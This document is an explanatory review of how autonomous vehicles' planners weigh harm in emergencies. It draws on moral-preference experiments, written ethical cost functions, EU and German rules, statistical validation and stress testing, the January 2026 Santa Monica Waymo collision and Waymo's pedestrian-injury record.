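- Skulmowski and colleagues gave participants 2.5 seconds to steer a virtual trolley. They saved a group over one person in 96% of trials. When choosing between one man and one woman, they sacrificed the man about 58% of the time.
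- Suter and Hertwig found that people who had to answer within eight seconds were less willing to sacrifice one person for several in difficult cases than people who first thought for three minutes.

The way researchers present a dilemma can also affect how people respond. Francis and colleagues tested whether people would push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley and save five others. About 10% said they would in a written version, while up to 70% did in virtual reality. For traffic dilemmas, though, *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019) found only minor differences between virtual reality and text.

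Keeling's (2017) commentary, *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, reconstructs the argument for using such data. The argument is that moral judgements depend on context, so a car should follow the judgements people make in the same context. But a judgement can depend on context and still be wrong. The participants' tendency to sacrifice men is not in itself a reason for a developer to copy it.

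The values also don't combine easily with probabilities. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that they could help a car choose between almost certainly killing a dog and taking a 5% risk of injuring a human. If the dog has a value of 1 and the human a value of 5, the expected loss from risking the human is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, which is less than 1, so the car spares the dog. Subtracting 0.9 from both values gives 0.1 and 4.1. The model fits choices between pairs exactly as well as before, because the difference is still 4. But the expected loss from risking the human is now about 0.2, which is more than 0.1, so the car hits the dog.

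Choices between two victims can't settle which set of values is right when the outcomes are certain. Researchers would need to include uncertain outcomes in the simulator and assume a rule for how people weigh them. Roff notes that people systematically violate the usual rule, expected utility, in well-known experiments on risky choice.

### Stated judgements and votes

The largest collection of stated judgements comes from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors two outcomes of an unavoidable crash and asked which they preferred. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reported almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied between cultures.

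In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Noothigattu and colleagues built a voting rule from the judgements of about 1.3 million people. They fitted a set of weights to each person's answers, with one weight for each feature of the possible victims, then averaged the weights across people to rank the options in a new dilemma. Like IRL, the method infers weights from choices, but the choices are answers to a questionnaire.

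Averaging can give some voters more influence than others. Suppose 60 people slightly favour sparing A, with a difference of 1 in the logistic formula, so each would choose A 73% of the time. Another 40 favour B with a difference of 3, so each would choose B 95% of the time. The average difference is (60 × 1 − 40 × 3) ÷ 100 = −0.6, so the car would spare B, although most voters lean towards A. Even if stronger preferences should count for more, these numbers measure how consistently people answer, and somebody who clicks through the questions carelessly may care just as much.

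Himmelreich argues that some such compromise is unavoidable because people disagree about morality and a car's values need broad acceptance. Keeling agrees that acceptance is necessary but denies that it is enough. If the public voted for an immoral principle, its immorality would be a reason to reject the result. Somebody also has to choose which features people vote on. The Moral Machine asked about age, sex and social status, so it could produce preferences on all three, whether or not a car should consider them.

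Sütfeld and colleagues describe a survey that addressed risk more directly, in which Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson asked people which of two road-safety measures they would fund. Respondents cared more about the number of life-years saved than the number of lives, so their answers still favoured the young. They also valued pedestrians above car drivers of the same age. The questions concerned policies that protect unidentified people, which is closer to a developer's position than choosing between two people shown on a screen.

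### Planners with written principles

A developer can instead write the values into the planner. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger et al., 2023) takes this approach. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes the planner as scoring candidate paths on five principles: reducing total risk, protecting whoever is worst off, treating people equally, taking account of responsibility, and limiting the risk to any one person. The scoring function plays the same role as in an IRL planner, but people choose its weights rather than learning them from demonstrations.

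Li and Okhrin borrow the planner's estimate of harm and use it to train a car by reinforcement learning. For each road user, risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm. Harm ranges from 0 to 1 and rises with how much the collision would change the person's speed. If a 2,185-kilogram car hits a stationary 80-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, the calculated change is about 48 km/h for the pedestrian and 2 km/h for the car.

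The ethical cost combines three principles:

cost = *a* × average risk + *b* × average difference in risk between people + *c* × (worst harm)^γ.

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set the importance of each principle, and γ, which is at least 1, sets how sensitive the last term is to severe harm. The worst-harm term ignores probability, so an unlikely but severe injury counts in full. Training maximises an ordinary driving reward while trying to keep the total cost below a limit.

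The researchers trained on 1,300 Waymo scenarios and tested on 75 others. They compared the ethical version with a "selfish" version that counted only risk to the car and a standard version with no risk cost. The table gives the average risks, using the strictest cost limit for the ethical and selfish versions.

| Version | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.071 | 0.029 |
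| Selfish | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Standard | 0.398 | 0.082 |

The ethical version did best on both measures, but the selfish version reduced risk to others about nine tenths as much. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from more cautious driving, which helps everyone, rather than from how the car divides risk. In one scenario, the ethical car stayed behind a cyclist while the others tried to overtake with little room. This is a good result for ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show what the car would do if it had to endanger somebody.

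The risk estimate handles uncertainty about pedestrians poorly, because it is zero unless the car's planned path overlaps the other person's expected path. Someone who will probably stay on the kerb but might step out therefore adds no risk to the estimate. Training also used pedestrians' recorded future movements, with some noise added, and a car on the road would not have that information.

The ordinary reward also contains trade-offs. It subtracts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for leaving the road. Li and Okhrin say that their ethical cost treats all road users equally, but the ordinary reward penalizes hitting a pedestrian or cyclist more than hitting a vehicle. It also penalizes leaving the road as much as hitting a person.

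de Moura and colleagues tested three moral theories in a simulated dilemma with two pedestrians and an oncoming vehicle. They measured harm as a person's change in speed multiplied by a vulnerability factor. The *utilitarian* policy minimised total expected harm. The *contractarian* policy, based on John Rawls's theory of justice, started from the most equal distribution of harm and then reduced the largest harm, provided nobody else's increased. The *egalitarian* policy weighted harms by how unevenly they fell.

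The car hit a pedestrian under all three policies, at 3.1 metres per second with the utilitarian policy, 4 with the contractarian and 4.5 with the egalitarian. With the egalitarian policy, the car sped up just after deliberation.

The agreement depends heavily on the vulnerability factor, which the researchers set to 1 for both pedestrians and vehicle occupants because the speeds were low. The utilitarian policy's chosen action had a total expected harm of 4.96, of which 3.90 fell on a pedestrian. Hitting the other vehicle while steering the opposite way had a total of 10.36, none of it to pedestrians. If pedestrians had a factor above about 2.4, that collision would have had the lower total of the two, and the same moral theory would have ranked it above the chosen action.

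### A pedestrian and a cyclist

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road too close for the car to stop. If the car brakes in its lane, it has a 50% chance of hitting the pedestrian at reduced speed, with a harm of 0.4. If it swerves, it misses the pedestrian but has a 20% chance of hitting a cyclist in the cycle lane, with a harm of 0.7. The occupants are safe either way. Multiplying probability by harm gives a risk of 0.20 to the pedestrian if the car brakes and 0.14 to the cyclist if it swerves.

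Observed driving is not a trustworthy source of values for emergencies. An IRL model might have separate weights for pedestrians and cyclists, but it would have learned them from ordinary passing. Drivers often pass close to cyclists because they share the road, so the model could give cyclists a lower weight. The car could then swerve towards a cyclist to avoid a pedestrian, even though the weight reflects the width of roads rather than a judgement about whom to injure.

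A model of simulator choices like Sütfeld and colleagues' gives no basis for choosing between two adults of equal value. It could compare the risks of 0.20 and 0.14 only if somebody added a rule for combining value with probability. A voting rule based on the Moral Machine has a similar gap, because the Moral Machine's questions treated outcomes as certain and didn't include cyclists. If the rule treated the cyclist as a law-abiding pedestrian, it might well spare the cyclist when the other person had crossed illegally, even if the cyclist's risk were tiny.

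Written principles do produce answers, but not the same one. With γ = 1, Li and Okhrin's formula gives:

| Part of the cost | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.067 | 0.047 |
| Average difference in risk | 0.133 | 0.093 |
| Worst harm | 0.400 | 0.700 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.600 | 0.840 |

With equal weights, the car brakes because the possible injury to the cyclist is worse. If the weight on worst harm falls below a fifth of the other two, the car swerves. It also swerves under the utilitarian and contractarian policies, because swerving has the lower total risk and distributes risk more equally. Under Lawlor's principle, the car brakes because the cyclist is where a cyclist should be and a 14% risk is far from negligible.

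The utilitarian answer can also change with the estimates. If the chance of hitting the cyclist were 30% instead of 20%, the cyclist's risk would be 0.21 and the car would brake. A written principle makes the disagreement visible, but it can't correct a poor estimate of where the cyclist will be.

### Personal characteristics and the law

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government published rules for automated driving. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan report in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* that the first two rules make safety for all road users the technology's main purpose and allow licensing only if it promises to reduce harm. Another rule prohibits distinguishing between people in unavoidable accidents by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows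 that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

The commission's rules are guidance, but EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, is binding. When every option puts human life at risk, the regulation bars the system from weighting people by personal characteristics. This excludes a planner that uses the Moral Machine's preference for the young. The rule doesn't settle the choice between the pedestrian and the cyclist, since being on a bicycle is presumably not a personal characteristic in this sense.

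A learned reward could break the rule even if it has no feature for age. Suppose drivers in the recordings left less room for small figures because they noticed them later. A model with a feature for the height of a detected person might learn a penalty weight of 10 for an adult and 7 for a child. In an emergency, a risk of 0.25 to the adult would then give a penalty of 2.5, and a risk of 0.30 to the child a penalty of 2.1, so the car would endanger the child even though the child's risk was higher.

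An engineer checking the list of features might not suspect that height, which the car has good reasons to measure, stood in for age. Removing height may not help if walking speed or clothing carries similar information. If a deep network computes the reward from camera images, there may be no list to check.

Accurate estimates of harm create a harder problem, because the same impact is more likely to kill an elderly person than a young adult. A car that minimises expected deaths would therefore have a reason to steer towards the young adult. The German rule's reference to physical constitution seems to prohibit this, but ignoring frailty makes the estimate of harm less accurate. Li and Okhrin's formula also depends slightly on the person, because it includes body mass. If the car used each person's actual mass, the formula would give a 25-kilogram child a change in speed about 2.5% larger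 than that of an 80-kilogram adult hit by the same car. Anyone who reads the formula can find this difference and decide whether to remove it.

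## How emergency behaviour can be validated

*Validation* means gathering evidence that a system does what it should in the conditions it will meet. It is needed because reading a planner's formula won't show whether the car stops when a child runs into the road. For a planner with an inferred reward, validation can refer to three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | A failed test |
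|---|---|---|
| The vehicle avoids or softens collisions | Simulations, track tests, crash records | It hits a pedestrian whom an attentive driver would have missed, or hits them faster |
| Its reward matches the demonstrators' | Choices by drivers whose recordings it never saw, including in unfamiliar conditions | It predicts that drivers will go where most of them yield |
| Its trade-offs are acceptable | Law, moral argument, the views of people exposed to the risk | Disputed, apart from breaches of the law |

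If a car brakes sooner than any human would, it will do well at avoiding collisions but badly at matching its human demonstrators. A car that faithfully copied the drivers in the Shanghai near misses would match its demonstrators but do badly at avoiding collisions. Siebinga and colleagues' modelled motorway drivers did badly on both measures, since only 40% of them changed lane as the human had and many of the rest crashed.

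Acceptability is harder to test because there are no agreed right answers. In the earlier example of the pedestrian and the cyclist, the car should swerve if the aim is the lowest total risk, and brake if the cyclist is entitled to be safe in the cycle lane. A tester who marks the swerve as a failure has already chosen the cyclist's entitlement over the lowest total risk. Some failures are still clear. A car that chooses by age breaks the rules on personal characteristics, and a car that brakes where its developer promised it would swerve isn't doing what it was approved to do. But a car could pass both checks and still trade off people's risks in a way that half the public finds wrong.

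### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a planner goes through a number of simulated emergencies without hitting anybody. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound becomes about 4.7 ÷ *n*, and the developer needs about 4,700 trials in total.

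Few experiments so far have run nearly enough trials to establish a low failure rate. None of Crosato and colleagues' nine policies hit the simulated pedestrian, but each drove only 100 episodes, so each could have a failure rate of up to 3%. Li and Okhrin used 75 test scenarios, so even a policy that passed them all could have a failure rate of up to about 4%.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the emergencies the car will meet. If a developer makes ten slightly different copies of each of 300 scenes, a planner that handles one copy will probably handle the other nine. The 3,000 trials may then provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, which raises the bound from 0.1% to nearly 1%.

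It is much easier to show that a driving system is unsafe than to show that it is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, which they put at roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A system with that crash rate has only a 5% chance of driving 1,000 miles without a crash. It would take a million miles without a crash to show that a system is at least as good as the human average they used, which was about one crash in 330,000 miles.

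Changing the software complicates the count, because miles driven by the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. After Waymo's robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses, the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 and updated their software. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, federal regulators are asking whether the update worked, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Testers can easily check how a vehicle behaves around a school bus because the law gives the right answer and buses carry cameras, but they have neither advantage in an emergency.

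### Searching for the likeliest collision

Developers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to occur. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a method that treats this search as a reinforcement-learning problem. The car's software stays fixed while a second program controls the car's surroundings and searches for the most probable way to make it crash.

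In their crosswalk example, the car starts 35 metres from the crossing at 11.2 metres per second, about 40 km/h. One pedestrian starts 2 metres away, walking at 1 metre per second. The search program decides how the pedestrian moves and how large the errors in the car's sensors are. Its reward has three parts:

- A collision ends the run with a reward of 0, the best possible result.
- A run that ends without a collision costs 100,000 points, plus 10,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end. The second amount teaches the program early on to bring them closer together.
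- Every step before the end costs more the more unusual the pedestrian's movement and the sensor errors are.

The last part keeps the search realistic. In the basic version, the penalty for a step is the negative logarithm of its probability, so adding the penalties is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the program finds one collision in which the pedestrian makes three moves with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01 and their total penalty is 4.6. Another collision needs moves with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, for a product of 0.0025 and a total penalty of 6.0. The program ranks the first higher because it is four times as likely.

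The car in this example could stop before the crossing by braking gently, at 1.8 metres per second squared. Any collision the program finds therefore depends on something going wrong, such as sensor errors that hide the pedestrian or a sudden change of direction. Engineers can then judge whether the car should have coped. Nobody would call some of these collisions driving faults, because the method counts any contact between the car and the pedestrian, whatever the cause.

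Finding the most likely failure gives an upper limit on the probability of any other single failure, but not on the total probability of failure. If the most likely collision has a probability of 1 in a million and 1,000 others are almost as likely, the car's overall risk is close to 1 in 1,000. Koren and colleagues also warn that the search can settle on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall, and that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scene.

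That last requirement is difficult to meet because the program can rank collisions only if it has the probability that a pedestrian will stop halfway, turn back or start to run. IRL models of pedestrians are one possible source of these probabilities, but any behaviour missing from the recordings will also be missing from the models.

### Generated near misses and the problem of circularity

Developers can also simulate large numbers of encounters. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) started with 336 real encounters filmed by drones, all with a curved time to collision below 5 seconds. They trained a simulated driver and a simulated pedestrian on these encounters, then trained both further with reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator. Whenever the time to collision fell below 5 seconds, the trained model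 took over from CARLA's autopilot. This produced 198,157 episodes at two locations, with four crossing directions at each.

The generated movements were close to the real ones, with an average error of 7 centimetres along the path and 14 centimetres at its end. Pu and colleagues also report that the severity of the conflicts statistically matched real data and that the evasive behaviour was indistinguishable from real behaviour in a Turing test. Conflicts became more common as speed rose, and pedestrians yielded more often to cars that were close or fast.

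A planner that got through all these episodes without a collision would have an upper bound on its collision rate of about 1.5 in 100,000 by the rule of three. That bound would be badly misleading, because nearly 600 episodes are generated for each real encounter, and they all share eight layouts and one model of how pedestrians behave. If 1 pedestrian in 500 freezes in front of a car, there is about an even chance that none of the 336 did, and generating more episodes doesn't by itself supply the missing behaviour. Pu and colleagues let their agents keep learning in simulation so that they wouldn't just repeat the original data, which probably adds variety. But a reaction learned in CARLA isn't evidence that real people react that way, and matching known encounters doesn't show that the simulation is right about unknown ones.

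The problem gets worse when the planner under test learned from data similar to the simulated pedestrian's. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 pedestrians never notice the approaching car and keep walking. These people are mostly missing from recordings of encounters that ended without a collision. From these recordings, the planner learns that pedestrians give way if the car keeps going, and the simulated pedestrian learns to give way. The test can't reveal the planner's mistake because the simulated pedestrian behaves as the planner expects. The planner then passes 3,000 trials and appears to have a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, although on the road it could hit 5 in every 1,000 pedestrians whom it expects to give way.

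Pu and colleagues' simulated pedestrian is also limited as a test because it learned alongside a driver with human-like reactions. If a developer replaces that driver with a new planner, the pedestrian must respond to driving that was not part of its training.

Developers can reduce this circularity but can hardly remove it. They can test against pedestrians from a different city, or against models built on other assumptions, such as Wang and colleagues' pedestrian model, which simulates limited eyesight. Stress testing also helps if the pedestrian can make any move, however rare in the data, as in the crosswalk example. Track tests with dummies depend least on the recordings, but somebody still has to decide how the dummy moves.

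### Compared with which driver?

A car can't avoid every collision, since a person may step out too close for any vehicle to stop in time. A test therefore needs a standard for which collisions were avoidable, and regulators and companies mostly ask whether an imaginary human driver could have avoided them.

Waymo's version, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict"), models a driver who is sober, awake and already looking at the right place. The modelled driver begins to respond once the evidence has become surprising enough, so it responds later to a pedestrian who drifts slowly towards the road than to one who leaps into it. Waymo fitted this timing to recordings of real conflicts. In reconstructions of fatal crashes that Waymo published in 2022, the modelled driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%. NIEON is a more demanding comparison than the average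 driver, because few real drivers are always attentive, but Waymo built both the model and the software it is compared with.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, refers to a "competent and careful human driver". Its guidance includes a simple model of how this driver responds when another vehicle cuts in. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and can then brake at up to about 7.6 metres per second squared. The regulation was written for motorway-like roads where pedestrians are prohibited, so the model is of little use for judging how a vehicle should respond to a child emerging from between parked cars. The UN forum responsible for vehicle rules scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a much broader regulation for automated driving.

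Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, still the Union's approval law for fully automated vehicles, manufacturers are to set acceptance criteria using, among other things, data on competent and careful driving. The regulation includes an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 30 million hours without a death, or 600 million miles at an average of 20 mph.

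In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent" human drivers. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so in 2026 the Act had set the standard in outline, but it had not yet been applied to ordinary approvals.

A reaction-time model describes competent driving rather well, but it leaves out most of what people mean by "careful" driving, because a careful driver slows down before there is a hazard to react to.

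### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest public account is a preliminary one from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates the causes of transport accidents, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

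The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, walked round its front and ran across the street through the gap behind a large SUV. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and later reported minor injuries. Santa Monica police, quoted in Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), said she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty.

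Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so on these figures the robotaxi's impact had at most (6 ÷ 14)², or about 18%, of the energy of the modelled human driver's.

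If the speeds are right, this is a large benefit to the child, but the comparison is sensitive to the reaction time assumed for the human driver. Suppose both cars brake at 8 metres per second squared. The Waymo car then needs about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the human-driven car needs about 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14. A car at 17 mph covers the two-metre difference in about a quarter of a second, so the claimed advantage comes from starting to brake that much sooner. If the modelled human had reacted 0.15 seconds faster, the impact would have been at about 10 mph. If the reaction had been 0.15 seconds slower, it would have been at the full 17. Waymo's statement did not include the simulation or its settings, so outsiders can't check where in that range the human driver's impact speed should be.

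A more important objection is that the human in the comparison starts at 17 mph. A careful driver might have been going more slowly past a school at drop-off time. This can be put in numbers without knowing how hard the car braked, because steady braking reduces the *square* of the speed by the same amount over each metre. Between the start of braking and the collision, the robotaxi lost 17² − 6² = 253 of these squared units and the modelled human lost 17² − 14² = 93. Suppose the girl had appeared at the same distance from a slower car. Each driver would have had at least as much room to brake, which gives the following contact speeds:

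| Approach speed | Robotaxi's reactions | Modelled human's reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11.5 mph or less |
| 11 mph | Stops in time | 5.3 mph or less |

At 15 mph, the robotaxi would have stopped before reaching her. An attentive human who had slowed to 11 mph would have hit her more gently than the robotaxi did, despite reacting later.

The car was travelling well below the 25 mph limit that applied at the point of impact, but the NTSB places the collision only about 40 feet beyond the end of a school zone with a 15 mph limit. A queue of cars outside a school in the morning is also a fairly strong sign that children are about to get out. Passing 100 metres of such traffic at 11 mph instead of 17 takes about seven seconds longer. Recordings from ordinary school mornings could show whether careful drivers actually drive that slowly on 24th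 Street. Shimosaka and colleagues' work on defensive driving suggests how IRL could help, since their method models a driver's speed before any child appears.

The federal safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), framed its inquiry in much the same way. In its *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the investigation on 28 January, NHTSA asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby. It also intends to examine how the system is meant to behave in school zones and whether the system obeys the speed limits there.

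Neither inquiry seems to have reached a public conclusion. NHTSA's is a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, and covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB's account of 3 March gives no probable cause. A later Straits Times report on the school-bus inquiry mentions the January investigation but gives no outcome. NHTSA asked Waymo for its simulations of the event, an explanation of the software's decisions, and details of how its cars recognise children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply shows the questions, but the spaces for the answers are blank.

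### Pedestrian injuries in the robotaxi data

One collision can't show whether a fleet is safe for pedestrians, but by 2026 much better evidence was available. Waymo's published figures on its own cars cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, seven crashes injured a pedestrian, presumably including the one in Santa Monica. Average human drivers would have had about 93 such crashes, so Waymo's cars had 93% fewer.

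Waymo's researchers estimated the 93 by dividing the crashes in police records by the miles people drove, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They adjusted the result for the parts of each city where the robotaxis drive most, and raised it to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to police. For its own cars, Waymo counts every crash with an alleged injury that it must report to the regulator, whoever was at fault.

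Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the expected number falls from 93 to about 63, and the reduction is still 89%. The reduction is also too large for chance to explain. Seven observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average of roughly 3 to 14 over the same distance, so if the benchmark is right, the reduction would be between 84% and 97%.

Independent evidence supports the same conclusion but is less specific, because it covers all crashes that people would typically report to the police, not only those with pedestrians. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities. The IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 per million miles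 for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, on a small sample.

Waymo's own figures have changed little as its mileage has grown. An early analysis by Waymo's researchers, cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, and the company's current figure for all injury crashes is 82%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that reports driverless crashes, but it compares the mix of crash types and can't show how often crashes happen. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available, so the good results shouldn't be credited to robotaxis in general.

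The cars also operate in favourable conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that they drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) also point to their limited operating conditions. The same article reports that a Waymo, apparently not at fault, was one of the vehicles in an August crash in Dallas that killed a pedestrian. The published count excludes this crash because it ends in June and doesn't cover Dallas.

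The record is strong evidence that this vehicle injures fewer pedestrians than the average driver does, but it is less informative about emergencies. A fleet could get the same 93% by braking very well when somebody runs out, or by driving so cautiously that people rarely run out too close to it. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the 93% isn't a comparison with the competent and careful driver described in the regulations.

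The figures also do not isolate the effect of IRL, because they measure a whole service, including its sensors, maps, planner and choice of streets. To measure what an inferred reward contributes, a company would have to compare the same cars running with an inferred scoring function and with one written by hand. At seven pedestrian injuries in 271 million miles, that comparison would take a very long time on the road, so it would have to rely mostly on near misses and simulation.

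### Checks on the reward itself

Crash data arrive late and describe the whole vehicle. An engineer can examine an inferred reward before the car leaves the garage, and the cheapest way is to compare it with another one. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues published a measure called EPIC for this purpose. For rewards that build up over time, it first removes differences that can't change the best policy, such as the free state values in Cao and colleagues' formula. It then calculates how strongly the two rewards are correlated over a set of situations:

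distance = √((1 − correlation) ÷ 2).

The distance is 0 if one reward is just a rescaled version of the other and 1 if they are exact opposites. A single choice with known outcomes needs no preparation, so the earlier examples can go straight into the formula:

| Cost functions compared | Situation | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original crosswalk weights and the same weights doubled | Crosswalk | 1 | 0 |
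| Original weights and those fitted to near misses only | Crosswalk | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Occupant's weight of 0 and of 30 | Crosswalk | 1 | 0 |
| Occupant's weight of 0 and of 30 | Pedestrian and barrier | −1 | 1 |

The comparison clearly detects the effect of the near-miss filter from the earlier example, with a distance of 0.49 between two rewards fitted to the same drivers. The last two rows are more worrying because two planners that value the occupant's safety completely differently look identical at the crosswalk and as different as possible in front of the barrier. A comparison on ordinary scenes would have missed this difference. The choice of situations largely determines what the check can find, so the set has to include emergencies that no driver in the data faced.

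The other difficulty is that the drivers' true reward is unknown, so a learned reward can't be compared with it. A developer can instead fit one reward to half of the drivers and another to the rest, or fit rewards to recordings from two cities, and compare the two. A large distance between them means that at least one is unreliable as a general account of drivers. A small distance is weaker evidence that they are reliable, because both could lack the same feature, such as eye contact.

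Engineers can find some errors by inspecting the weights. Abbeel and Ng's indifferent driver received a small reward for crashing, which anyone reading the list would question. A weight that looks reasonable but was unaffected by the data is harder to spot, but engineers can catch it by training twice from different starting values. If the weight for the occupant starts at 0 in one run and 30 in the other, and neither value changes, the recordings contain no information about it and somebody has to choose it openly. Any penalty on large weights should be switched off for this test, because it would pull the weight to zero in both runs and hide the problem. For a deep network without a readable list of weights, engineers can move a simulated pedestrian half a metre at a time and plot how the score changes.

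In a *counterfactual replay*, engineers take a recorded encounter, change one detail and run the planner again. This avoids the need for a correct answer, because what matters is how the decision changes:

- If the pedestrian becomes more likely to be hit, the planner shouldn't become less willing to brake.
- If an adult becomes an equally exposed child of the same height and speed, the choice should stay the same under the rules on personal characteristics.
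- If the two possible victims swap places and take their risks with them, the car's choice should swap too.

If a planner fails one of these tests, a utilitarian and a follower of Lawlor could both recognise the fault. Passing them proves only that the planner is consistent, and it could still be unfair. The replay should also begin early enough to test the planner's behaviour before the emergency. A replay of Santa Monica that starts when the girl appears can test only the braking, but starting as the car turns into 24th Street also tests whether the planner slows down beside the queue.

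A developer also has to ask people whether they accept the trade-offs. Those asked should include pedestrians, cyclists, parents and people who never drive, since they bear risks that mostly benefit the car's occupants. They would need to see probabilities, not just certain deaths as in the Moral Machine, and to judge the finished planner's choices rather than a description of its principles. If 400 people review a set of replays and 60% find the car's behaviour acceptable, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The developer would still have to decide whether 60% is enough, particularly if most of the objections come from cyclists. It would help to set the threshold, for each group as well as overall, before anybody sees the results.

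Some affected people have offered their opinion unasked. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while pupils were arriving or leaving, after its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. The districts wanted fewer chances for an emergency to happen and weren't judging how the cars would behave in one. A planner can't choose to keep the car off the street if all its candidate trajectories begin with the car already there.
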